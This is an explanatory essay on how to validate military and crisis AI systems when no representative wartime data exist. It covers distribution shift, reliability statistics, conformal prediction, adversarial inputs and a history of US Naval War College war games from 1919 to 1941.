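# Validating AI for wars, crises and other conditions with no representative data

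## What it means to have no representative data

Engineers usually validate an AI system by testing it on examples of the work it will do. A bank, for example, can test a fraud detector on last month's transactions. But some systems matter most in conditions that supply no such examples, such as a major war, a nuclear crisis or an unprecedented disaster. Developers train and test these systems on substitutes like peacetime records, exercises or simulations, and then have to argue that the results will hold in the real conditions. The possible strength of that argument depends a lot on which data are missing and why.

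In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target recogniser, a program that picks out weapons in sensor data. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost straight above. Its accuracy fell to about 25 percent, although its confidence scores implied that it was right 90 percent of the time. Simpson blamed the people who had fed it the wrong training data.

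The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle, which gets most of the attention, and Simpson did not separate their effects. Defense One printed no sample size or description of the model, so 25 percent is one officer's round figure for one experimental program. The case also predates the US war on Iran, in which the military had struck more than 13,000 targets by April 2026 and had used AI to help prioritise targets and build strike packages, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). It is still worth studying because the program's accuracy collapsed and its output gave no sign of it.

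A move from peace to war can do the same thing on a larger scale. The inputs change, the program keeps applying the rule it learned, and the people who rely on it may find out only afterwards. But the recogniser's testers had several advantages that a force going to war lacks. They knew where the missiles were, so they could score the program's answers. The right answer did not depend on the viewpoint, whereas in war the same input can call for a different answer. A column of trucks leaving a barracks is probably a drill in an ordinary week but may well be an attack in a week of crisis. Nobody in Simpson's account was trying to fool the program. And once the testers knew the fault, it was clear that they needed more pictures from above.

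### How the models learn

The way an image classifier learns may help explain the recogniser's confident errors. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that machine learning developers let a model arrive at a procedure for finding the answer from many examples, with correction for wrong outputs, instead of writing the procedure themselves. To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers. The model combines those numbers using adjustable values called parameters, of which a vision model may have hundreds of millions, and produces a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "missile", "truck" and "neither". A training program compares the scores with the label a person gave the picture, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next picture. After enough rounds, the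 model does well on pictures like the ones it trained on, but the training does not determine how it scores pictures unlike them. Because most classifiers force the scores to add up to 100 percent, one label can easily score high even on an unfamiliar picture. Such a score compares the labels with each other and is little evidence that the picture resembles anything in the training set. This is one plausible explanation for a program that is right 25 percent of the time but reports 90 percent confidence, though Simpson did not explain how his program computed its confidence.

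To train a language model, a program takes a passage of text and has the model assign a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. It then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually came next, and repeats this over an enormous body of documents. Developers afterwards train the model further on examples of good answers, on people's ratings and on its own attempts at tasks they can score, such as fixing software. People then use these models for work quite different from what the training explicitly aimed at. The Department of Defense gives the example of ChatGPT, whose ability to write computer programs somewhat surprised its developers. A tester therefore has to find out how well the model does its assigned task and which other tasks it can do reliably. In February 2025 the department's guidebook described the testing of generative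 AI, which includes language models, as "still in its infancy".

The training text contains a great deal about war, including histories, memoirs, field manuals and novels, but the model has never acted in one. Developers can let a model attempt a million software repairs and score each by whether the program runs, but they cannot let it make choices in a real war and score them by what followed. The writing is also a skewed sample. Survivors wrote it, mostly knowing how events turned out, and much of what decided those events stayed secret or was never written down. The writing on nuclear war between major powers consists only of theory, plans and fiction. Training on all this text may still be useful. Staff officers at the end of a long peace have also studied war without fighting in one, and armies still see value in their education.

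### Regimes, samples and shifts

A regime is a set of conditions under which a system operates. Peacetime patrol is one regime and large-scale war is another. Data are representative if they come from the conditions in which people will use the system, in roughly the proportions in which those conditions occur.

*Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) found no generally accepted definition of "representative", and it emphasizes the contrast between two common meanings. A representative sample can be a miniature of the population, with every group at its true share, or it can provide coverage, with at least one example of each relevant kind, however rare. An army can get some way towards coverage by staging situations such as a night attack or a river crossing with the radios jammed. It cannot reproduce the true proportions, because nobody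 knows how often each situation would come up. Even coverage needs a list of the relevant kinds, which for a future war has to be forecast. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) makes the general point that nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population without knowing how that population is distributed.

Military testers still have to produce a dataset. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs the operational testing of AI-enabled systems, they hold back an independent test set that the developers never see. This set must be "operationally representative" and use pre-existing scenarios, such as defence planning scenarios. It may contain real data, synthetic data or both. For a war that has not happened, the test set therefore represents a planner's idea of the war, and a high score does not show whether that idea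 is accurate. The manual sensibly also calls for some examples unlike the training data, but someone has to imagine those too. As issued in December 2024, it does not apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), because the test procedures for them had not matured.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a system and the data it receives in use. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of models that predicted shopping and traffic well until habits changed in 2020. Formal readiness assessments can also miss the problem. The US military grades new technology on a nine-step readiness scale, and a technology reaches step 7 when a prototype has worked in an operational environment. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and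 Bailey, 2025) points out that an AI model might reach step 7 and still fail on inputs outside its training distribution, for example if a vision system trained mostly on desert is used to fight in jungle.

Extrapolation means giving answers for inputs beyond the range of the training data. With one variable the idea is simple: a model fitted to temperatures between 0 and 30 degrees extrapolates at 40. With many variables "range" needs a definition, and a common choice is the convex hull, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points,

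λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and all the λs adding up to 1.

By one definition, a model extrapolates when an input falls outside the convex hull of its training data. In two dimensions, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that with more than about 100 dimensions, a new input almost never falls inside the hull. Even a thumbnail image has more pixels than that. Image classifiers therefore almost always extrapolate by this definition, even when they work well, so the definition is not much use as a warning.

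Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, looked instead at the last hidden layer of typical networks, where the input has already been reduced to the features the network uses to produce its output. Most test samples did lie inside the hull there, but measures of closeness to the training data tracked accuracy better than being inside the hull did. That suggests a workable reading of "beyond the range" as far from anything in the training set. This reading is of limited help for war because somebody has to choose the features in which to measure the distance, and the features a model learned in peacetime may not be the ones that matter in war.

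### Why the data are missing

Simpson's team could, at least in principle, have collected the pictures they lacked, as driverless-car researchers routinely do. This is harder for a military because, as Defense One observed, Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to photograph from every side than pedestrians and streetlights. Effort and money can still narrow this gap, but effort helps less with four other kinds of gap.

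Some events have no representative data because they have never happened. No two major powers have fought a nuclear war, so there is no record of how leaders, crews and warning systems behave in one, and no experiment will supply it. Researchers can collect more data on related events, such as past crises and false alarms, but this leaves open how closely those events resemble a nuclear war.

Other events have happened before, but with different technology. The two world wars left enormous archives, and their armies had no satellites, small drones or software that recommended targets. Further work in the archives helps only with what has stayed the same since, which may include the behaviour of exhausted people or the difficulty of moving a division along one road. Researchers have to judge what has stayed the same, because they cannot determine it from the archives alone.

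Some events happen too rarely to provide a large sample. An analyst who wants to predict uprisings can gather huge quantities of social media posts and news reports, but as Probasco and colleagues note, the uprisings themselves number hundreds at most. Collecting more cases can solve this, but only slowly, because the analyst has to wait for new uprisings to happen. Looking further back in time provides more cases sooner, but older cases bring the problem of changed technology.

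The most awkward gap arises when an opponent changes its behaviour in response to the system. If a recogniser finds launchers by their outline, the other side has a reason to alter the outline or build decoys. Good intelligence work can uncover some of the rare and valuable capabilities that adversaries hide, but not their reaction to a system that nobody has fielded, because that reaction does not exist yet. After fielding, data on the reaction can be collected, but each batch describes an opponent who was reacting to an earlier version, so collection has to continue and never fully closes the gap.

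A large war between nuclear powers would involve all four gaps at once. UNIDIR (2021), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, similarly concluded that the harsh, changing and adversarial conditions of conflict generally make it hard to collect suitable data for autonomous systems, so users cannot always expect the performance they saw in testing.

### From test results to a claim about war

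Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what is needed in its intended use. If the specification for Simpson's recogniser had mentioned only oblique views, the program could have passed verification and still been useless to a crew flying overhead.

Test and evaluation is the military's process for collecting and judging evidence about how a system performs. The US Air Force has traditionally done it in two phases, described in the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023). Developmental testing checks whether the system meets its technical specifications. Operational testing checks whether representative personnel can accomplish the mission with it, in conditions as close as possible to those expected in combat. That depends on predicting combat conditions, but the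 report takes it as certain that fielded AI models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in ways that nobody anticipated.

Older weapons raise this problem too, but their testers can draw on physics. The Department of Defense compares machine learning with aircraft, whose behaviour mostly changes smoothly with speed and altitude. Engineers know in advance where it will not, for example near the speed of sound, so they can infer how an aircraft will behave between tested conditions from a limited number of flights. With most machine learning, no theory predicts where the sudden changes lie. They can occur intermittently in the middle of the tested range, and standard statistical test designs, which assume smooth behaviour between test points, tend to make the system look more predictable than it is. Applying peacetime results to war therefore takes much more justification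 than applying results from one test point to the next, which is already difficult.

An assurance case is one way to set out such a justification. It consists of claims, evidence and an argument that connects them. Suppose the claim is that a recogniser will find missile launchers in a war, and the evidence is that it found nine in ten during last summer's exercise. The argument must then also state that the recogniser will do with wartime images what it did with exercise images. This is the transfer assumption, the claim that what testers observed under tested conditions will hold in the untested regime. People often leave it unsaid. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same omission in the use of crash and testing records for driverless cars. It argues that accurate records do not support a claim about safety until someone has spelled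 out the assumptions that link the two. It treats the conditions of use as part of the claim, so anyone who extends the claim to new conditions must provide new evidence. A car company can usually get that evidence by driving in the new city with a safety driver aboard.

An air force has no data from a war that has not started, so it must support the transfer assumption in other ways. It could rely on a physical law that holds in both regimes, a good record of similar systems making similar transitions, or a design that limits how much the new conditions can affect the outcome. More results from the tested regime do not help by themselves. Another million exercise images would measure the recogniser's accuracy on exercises to within a fraction of a percent, but it would be as uncertain as before whether that accuracy would hold in war.

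## What statistics can establish about an unobserved regime

Suppose a navy buys a surveillance system for use in war. The system spends 0.1 percent of its operating hours in wartime, never fails in peace and always fails in war. Over its whole life it is 99.9 percent reliable, but that figure is useless to the navy because it almost entirely measures performance in peacetime.

Engineers define reliability for a stated operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the demands on a system in use. For a simple program, Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, gives the probability of failure on a random demand as

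Σ O(x) P(x),

where P(x) is the share of demand x in the profile, and O(x) is 1 if the program fails on x and 0 otherwise. If each hour counts as one demand, the surveillance system's lifetime figure is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001. In a profile that contains only war, it is 1. The program is the same in both cases and only P has changed.

A new profile can also expose faults that peacetime use almost never triggers. In a study of nine large IBM products that Zhao recounts, about a third of the observed faults were of a kind that showed up roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Such a fault barely affects reliability while use stays the same, but it may show up every day if the inputs that trigger it become common in war.

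### How many trials a claim needs

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore state with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. To support a claim of at most 1 failure in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 47,000 trials in total.

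The rule applies only if the system stays the same throughout, one trial does not influence the next, somebody judges each outcome correctly, and the trials come from the regime that the claim is about. Thirty thousand peacetime patrols without a failure support a claim about the next peacetime patrol, but the number of wartime trials, n, is still 0. The probability of seeing no failures in zero trials is (1 − p)⁰, which equals 1 whatever the failure rate p is, so the data are compatible with any wartime failure rate, including 100 percent.

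About 30 trials in a war, all without a failure, would be enough to support the modest claim that a system's failure rate there is below 10 percent. But 30 hours of one battle share the same weather, enemy and faulty maps, so they provide less information than 30 independent trials. Zhao makes the general point that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

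Peacetime tests can bound the wartime failure rate if the tester assumes a limit on how much the two demand profiles differ. If no kind of demand is more than w times as common in war as in the tests, and the system's response to each kind stays the same, then every term in Zhao's sum grows by a factor of at most w, and the bound of 3/n becomes 3w/n. With w = 1,000, 30,000 clean tests only show that the wartime failure rate is below 10 percent. If some kind of wartime demand never occurred in the tests, no finite w is large enough, and this method gives no bound.

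### The reliability papers of 1993

Aviation engineers faced a related problem around 1990. They could observe ordinary flight freely, but they needed reliability so high that testing for it would take too long. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

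One proposed solution was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by voting. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about once in 10 billion hours. But engineers have to assume that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli pointed out that if two versions actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably show no joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the failures were independent and that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was. Knight and Leveson had already run 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than would be expected if the failures were independent.

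Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explained that separately developed versions of a program fail together partly because some inputs are hard for all of them. When one version fails, the others are therefore more likely to fail too. A military force that buys target recognisers from three suppliers has the same problem. The three may rarely err together on clear peacetime images but all fail in heavy smoke.

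Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how much a clean record should change the mind of somebody who starts with no opinion. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the odds of another 1,000 are therefore even. Anyone who expects a million clean hours after testing for 1,000 must have expected them before the test. A good record with earlier products helps less than one might hope. If a development method has succeeded in n cases out of n, the expected probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so eight successes out of eight give 90 percent. Even that figure applies only if the new product resembles the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software.

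Littlewood and Strigini thought it impossible, with the methods of the time, to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. This is their most relevant point for war. A mechanical engineer can overload a part in the workshop and infer that it will survive a lighter load in service. They saw no way to do this with software, because nobody knew how to measure the "stress" that an environment puts on a program.

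Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and still thought it sound. By then, they observed, cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so much of the doubt had shifted to whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging the answers could be trusted. They also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Some engineers they respected rejected failure probabilities for software altogether, because they thought the figures tempted people to deceive themselves. Strigini (2025), in *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, defends using such probabilities because a formal argument can expose an outlandish claim and show which more modest one might be provable.

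Most military claims do not need to establish a failure rate as low as one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because simple and cautious designs may be easier for an enemy to defeat. To support a claimed wartime failure rate of 1 in 100, 300 trials without a failure would be enough. That is far fewer than a one-in-a-billion claim would require, but a force has no wartime trials before the war begins.

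### Prior beliefs and the link between regimes

If testing alone cannot support a claim, the remaining confidence has to come from other evidence, such as the quality of the design or experience with similar systems. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to add such evidence without overstating it. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor spreads belief over all possible failure rates in a prior distribution and updates it with test results. In the conservative version, described in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence justifies, then takes the least favourable result from all the priors that fit those beliefs.

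For example, an assessor may be 90 percent sure, from the design evidence, that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. If the system then handles 30,000 demands without a failure, the assessor can be 99.3 percent confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. This holds even under the least favourable prior, which places 90 percent of the probability at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 10 percent just above 1 in 10,000. Confidence in the stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 is still only 90 percent in the worst case, because the other 10 percent could lie just above that limit, where 30,000 demands without a failure are almost as likely.

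This is progress on the problem of 1993, but it does not carry over to a new regime. Salako and Muhammad stress that the method is conservative only relative to the chosen claim, beliefs and statistical model. The usual model treats all demands, past and future, as draws from one process. An assessor who uses it to support a wartime claim with peacetime tests is therefore assuming that wartime and peacetime demands come from the same process, and the search for the worst prior does not test that assumption.

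Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that logs that count a classifier's failures without separating false alarms from missed hazards can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when used cautiously. An air-defence system in peacetime has many chances to raise a false alarm and hardly any to miss a real attack, so its total failure count is a particularly poor guide to the misses. The paper also describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company releases a few driverless cars and uses their safe operation to justify releasing more. An air force could do this only in a war that began small and stayed small long enough to gather the evidence.

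The role of the transfer assumption is easy to see in Bayesian notation. Let θₚ be the failure rate in peace and θ_w the failure rate in war. If peacetime data bear on θ_w only through θₚ, then

p(θ_w | peacetime data) = ∫ p(θ_w | θₚ) p(θₚ | peacetime data) dθₚ.

The factor p(θ_w | θₚ) is the assessor's belief about how wartime performance relates to peacetime performance. Peacetime data affect only the other factor, so if the assessor treats the two rates as unrelated, those data don't change the estimate of θ_w. For example, *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) estimates the failure rate for each class of input separately, as 1/(2 + t), where t is the number of tests in that class, and weights it by the class's share of use. A peacetime class with 9,998 tests gets an estimate of 1 in 10,000, while a wartime class with no tests keeps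 the starting value of one half.

Most people would assume some link. Say an assessor is 90 percent sure that the two rates are equal, and otherwise has no idea what the wartime rate is, so that its expected value in that case is one half. After 9,998 clean peacetime trials the expected wartime failure rate is

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05.

After a million clean trials it is still about 0.05. More peacetime trials also cannot raise the 90 percent probability that the link holds, because a clean peacetime record is equally likely whether or not it does. Only evidence about the link, such as how earlier systems fared when war came, can raise that probability.

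*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) makes the same point about hidden traits such as a job applicant's diligence. When two accounts fit the observations equally well, a researcher can still use a prior to choose one, but the data have not confirmed that choice.

### Error bounds, reweighting and conformal prediction

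Machine learning theorists have tried to say how much worse a model can get when its inputs change. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a model h that chooses between two labels, and leaving out the corrections for finite samples, it is

error in war(h) ≤ error in peace(h) + ½d + λ.

Peacetime error is easy to estimate from labelled peacetime examples. The quantity d measures how much peacetime and wartime inputs differ, relative to the class of models under consideration. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of peacetime inputs and some fraction of wartime inputs, and ½d is the largest gap between those fractions over all pairs. Estimating d requires inputs from both regimes but no labels, so a force could begin in the first days of a war, but not before. The last term, λ, is the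 smallest sum of peacetime and wartime error that any single model in the class can achieve. Nobody can estimate λ without correct labels from the war.

The column of trucks that is a drill in peace and an attack in war shows why λ matters. The images may be identical in both cases, so d may be zero. But any rule that labels the column correctly in peace labels it wrongly in war, so its two errors add up to 1. If all inputs were like this, λ would be 1 and the bound would not rule out total failure. A model may still do well when the bound is high, because the bound is only an upper limit on its error. But without a value for λ, there is no basis for reporting a low bound.

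A common practical remedy is to reweight the peacetime data so that they resemble the new conditions. Each example gets the weight

w(x) = (frequency of x in war) / (frequency of x in peace),

and the weighted average error then estimates the wartime error. This works if the correct answer for a given input stays the same, the analyst knows both frequencies, and every wartime input also occurs in peace. The truck column violates the first condition, and before a war the analyst can only guess at the wartime frequencies.

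Coverage is the hardest requirement to get around. Suppose 10 of 10,000 peacetime records were collected under radio jamming, and half of all operations in a war face jamming. Each jammed record then gets a weight of 500, and each of the others a weight of about 0.5. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 40, and all the evidence about jamming still comes from 10 records. With no jammed records, the denominator in w(x) is zero and there is nothing to reweight.

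Conformal prediction is a popular way to attach a guarantee to almost any model. The developer sets aside 999 labelled examples, for instance, and scores each by how badly the model's output fits the correct label. For a new input, the method returns every label whose score is no higher than the 950th smallest of the 999. The returned set contains the correct label with at least 95 percent probability. The proof assumes nothing about the model, but it requires the 999 old examples and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 is equally probable. The score of the new input's correct label is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 95 percent chance of being among the lowest 950. If the 999 examples come from peacetime and the model handles wartime images badly, the scores of the correct labels for wartime images may all rank near 1,000,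 and the returned sets may almost never contain those labels.

Two papers relax conformal prediction's requirement that old and new data be exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) restores the coverage guarantee by reweighting the old examples, but this requires known weights and old examples that span the new conditions. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2023) bounds the loss of coverage by a measure of how far the old and new distributions differ. Nobody can calculate that measure before a war, and if the distributions differ completely, the bound guarantees nothing.

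Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the record* that recent work on extrapolation also depends on stated assumptions. One method they cite, by Pfister and Bühlmann, in effect assumes that a relationship changes no faster outside the observed range than inside it. If a tracker's error rose by at most 2 percentage points for every 10 extra targets in tests with up to 50 targets, this assumption limits the further rise at 100 targets to 10 points. The assumption is useful when there is a reason to believe it, such as a physical law, but it is hard to justify for a learned model whose behaviour can change abruptly even within the tested range. For language models, Zhao (November 2026) sets out a research programme for reliability claims and describes validating the whole approach as an open task.

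### Equal scores and different behaviour

The bounds above concern one model at a time, but developers also have to choose between models, and ordinary test scores may not show which will do better in war. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained copies of the same image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start and order the training. The copies scored almost equally on ordinary test images, but their scores differed much more on images that had been deliberately altered, for example by changing the contrast or adding blur. Copies of a model for detecting eye disease likewise had similar scores on the standard test but different scores on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data.

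A simple epidemic model shows how the same early data can fit very different outcomes. Early in an epidemic, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which each infected person infects others and D is the average length of the infection in days. With β = 0.3 and D = 10, the rate is 0.2 a day. With β = 0.7 and D = 2, it is also 0.2, so early case counts fit both versions equally well. But the first predicts that about 30 percent of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second less than 5 percent. Measuring how long people stay infected would show which version is right, and would help more than any extra precision in the early counts.

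Testers can look for hidden differences of this kind by deliberately changing the test data. Lincoln Laboratory (2021), a defence research centre run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised US military evaluators to do so. Such tests can eliminate models that fail under a plausible change, but only if someone thinks of that change. The laboratory also conceded that the bias from misjudging the real range of inputs is difficult to quantify.

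### When an opponent chooses the inputs

All the methods so far assume some distribution of inputs, even if an unfamiliar one, but in a war the enemy chooses many of the inputs. A recogniser might be right on 99.99 percent of peacetime images but always mistake a launcher under a certain pattern of netting for a barn. If the enemy discovers the pattern and puts that netting on every launcher, the recogniser will misidentify them all.

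The buyer therefore needs to know whether O(x) = 1 for any x that the enemy can find and has the means to produce, rather than the average, Σ O(x) P(x). Zhao distinguishes tests that imitate normal use, which are best for estimating a failure rate, from tests designed to find faults, and treats security against attackers as a separate argument from reliability. Against an opponent, tests designed to find faults are more relevant. Their results are hard to turn into a number, because one team's unsuccessful search does not limit what a better-funded team might find with more time.

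A system with known weaknesses can still be useful, because the enemy may never learn how it works, camouflage netting costs money, and a disguise that fools a camera may not fool a radar. Evidence for these limits has to come from intelligence work rather than the system's test scores, because they depend on the enemy's knowledge and resources.

### Judging forecasts only by extreme outcomes

After a war or disaster, people often look back at the forecasts for that event alone. This can make even a perfect forecast look bad. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38 degrees and a standard deviation of 1. The best forecast of the average outcome is 38, and over many such days its errors average zero. Now keep only the days that turned out hotter than 40 degrees, which are about 2.3 percent of them. Their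 average temperature is

38 + φ(2) / (1 − Φ(2)) = 38 + 0.0540 / 0.0228 ≈ 40.4,

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the area to its left. The perfect forecast looks about 2.4 degrees too low. If the cutoff rises to 41 degrees, it looks about 3.3 degrees too low.

Van Velthoven and colleagues prove in general that, for given forecast information, an ideal forecast of the mean is too low on average for outcomes selected above a threshold, and that raising the threshold never makes the gap smaller. Weather researchers disagree about how much this effect explains AI models' errors on record extremes. Scoring only the selected days also favors bad forecasters. Someone who predicted 41 degrees every day would do better on those days than the ideal forecaster, and terribly on all the others. A fair evaluation has to include ordinary days, so that false alarms count as well as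 misses.

Judging forecasts of war only by the wars that occurred can be misleading. Suppose an analyst gives a 5 percent chance of war in each of 100 crises, and 5 of them end in war. The analyst has the frequency exactly right, but a historian who studies only those five wars will find that the analyst thought war unlikely every time. Another analyst who always said 90 percent will seem more accurate. Collections of famous military failures can mislead in the same way, because they leave out the peacetime expectations that turned out to be right.

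## War games, exercises and doctrine compared with the wars that followed

Armed forces were predicting war from peacetime evidence long before AI systems existed, and many of the wars they prepared for came, so their record is some evidence about the transfer assumption. In a war game, opposing players make decisions in a simulated conflict and no real forces move. In an exercise, real forces rehearse without real combat. Doctrine, the official principles of how to fight, often rests on what officers concluded from war games and exercises.

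When a prediction and a war disagree, the fault may lie in how the umpires decided the results of combat, in the players' starting assumptions, or in what commanders did with the results. A wrong prediction counts against games as a method, but if a commander ignored a correct one, the fault is the commander's. Popular histories describe many ignored warnings, but the records do not support some of these stories.

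### The Naval War College games, 1919 to 1941

Between the world wars, the US Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, taught officers mainly through war games. The class of 1932 spent 304 of 326 days on them. Records of 318 games survive, and 127 of the 136 strategic games among them concerned a war with Japan.

A game usually began on charts. Two teams, each playing the commander and staff of one fleet, sat on opposite sides of a screen and wrote orders. They drew their ships' tracks on tracing paper, and the game's staff combined the tracks on a master plot that neither team could see. When the fleets met, everyone went to a tiled floor, where the teams fought with lead ships less than an inch long. Each move represented three minutes of battle and could take an hour to play.

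To work out the effect of gunfire, the players and umpires looked up the normal effect of a ship's guns in 200 pages of tables, then multiplied it by corrections for factors such as damaged guns, smoke, the roll of the ship and the sun's glare. A single move took 45 calculations. They measured damage in hits from 14-inch shells. A battleship could take 15 to 20 before it sank and a cruiser 3 to 5, while a destroyer seldom survived one. The results depended on the tables, and some entries had to be guesses because no two fleets had fought a carrier battle before 1942.

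The games had their clearest effect on the plan for crossing the Pacific. Early players had the American fleet dash to the Philippines and win one great battle. In a 1923 game, 15 of the fleet's largest warships were still active when it anchored there. In 1928, 10 were afloat at the end, and in 1933 only 7 came through undamaged and they still faced a fresh Japanese battle line. These counts measure slightly different things, but many players concluded that the dash could not be done. By 1935 the American side was advancing from island to island and building a base at Truk, in the Caroline Islands.

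The naval historian Norman Friedman, in a Hoover Institution essay, credits an evaluator's comments on the 1933 game with persuading the Chief of Naval Operations to revise the real war plan. The Navy carried out the revised plan in 1943–45, although it bypassed Truk. In a review of John Lillard's history *Playing War*, Logel (2016), a professor in the Naval War College's War Gaming Department, highlights the book's account of a 1933 report on six years of games against Japan. The report anticipated the Pacific war's supply problems and the need for many escort ships.

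This is probably the best prediction in the record. It held because the players' conclusion rested mostly on facts that the outbreak of war did not change. Honolulu is 4,767 nautical miles from Manila, ships burn about as much fuel in war as in peace, and a damaged ship still needs a dockyard.

Friedman (2018), in *Winning a Future War*, argues that war games made an enormous, perhaps decisive, contribution to turning the US Navy from a battleship fleet into one built around aircraft carriers. He contrasts this with the Royal Navy, whose college in the 1930s gave students a single lecture on naval aviation and a single game. He thinks the Royal Navy's wartime record in the air was generally not outstanding. The comparison is suggestive but involves only two navies. The Royal Air Force also controlled Britain's naval aircraft for most of the interwar years, which would have held British carriers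 back however many games their officers had played.

The games also missed a good deal. Players fought 71 tactical games between lines of battleships, 48 of them against the British, but the US Navy never fought the decisive gun battle they rehearsed. No game covered an invasion of Japan, which American staffs were seriously planning by 1945. Submarines took up about 3 percent of the rule book, compared with 25 percent for aircraft, and Lillard found that players learned less about submarines. During the war, American submarines sank more than half of Japan's merchant shipping.

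The American war games included Japanese night attacks, although night fighting often appears on lists of what the games missed. In the 1933 game, two massed Japanese torpedo attacks broke into the center of the American fleet in the dark. But the players lacked accurate information about Japanese equipment and training, including a torpedo with a far longer range than American intelligence believed possible. Off Savo Island in August 1942, Japanese cruisers sank four Allied cruisers in one night and lost no ship in the battle.

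According to Caffrey (2000), in *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*, the faculty dealt with this ignorance by changing Japan's strengths and weaknesses every year. One year the Japanese would be blind at night and have deadly torpedoes and fragile ships. Another year they would be superb at night, with tough ships and weak torpedoes. Students had to discover these traits during the game before they risked a decisive battle. A few months into the war, Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, sent two officers to search the files for games in which the simulated Japanese forces resembled the real ones, and they found two.

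This was clever teaching but hardly a forecast. If the faculty had tossed a coin for each of the three traits, one game in eight would have got all three right, which makes two or three of the final games over 22 years. The college's files covered the right kind of opponent, but nobody could tell which file it was until the war had started.

### Nimitz's claim that only the kamikaze was a surprise

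Nimitz studied at the Naval War College in Newport in 1922–23 and later returned to give *An Address to Naval War College* (Nimitz, 1960). He said that officers had played the war with Japan there in so many ways that nothing in it came as a surprise, "absolutely nothing except the kamikaze tactics". Kamikaze pilots deliberately crashed their aircraft into ships, from October 1944. People still quote his statement as evidence that war games work, though the National Maritime Historical Society's *Sea History 170* (2020) remarks that he was playing to his audience. The historian Craig Symonds made a softer claim in a 2014 lecture at the college, that somebody had anticipated every event "at some level", as reported in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning*.

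Fifteen years after the war ended, Nimitz was telling people who ran war games for a living how surprised he had felt. Taken literally, his claim is also false, because the failures of American torpedoes in the first two years of the war surprised nearly everyone.

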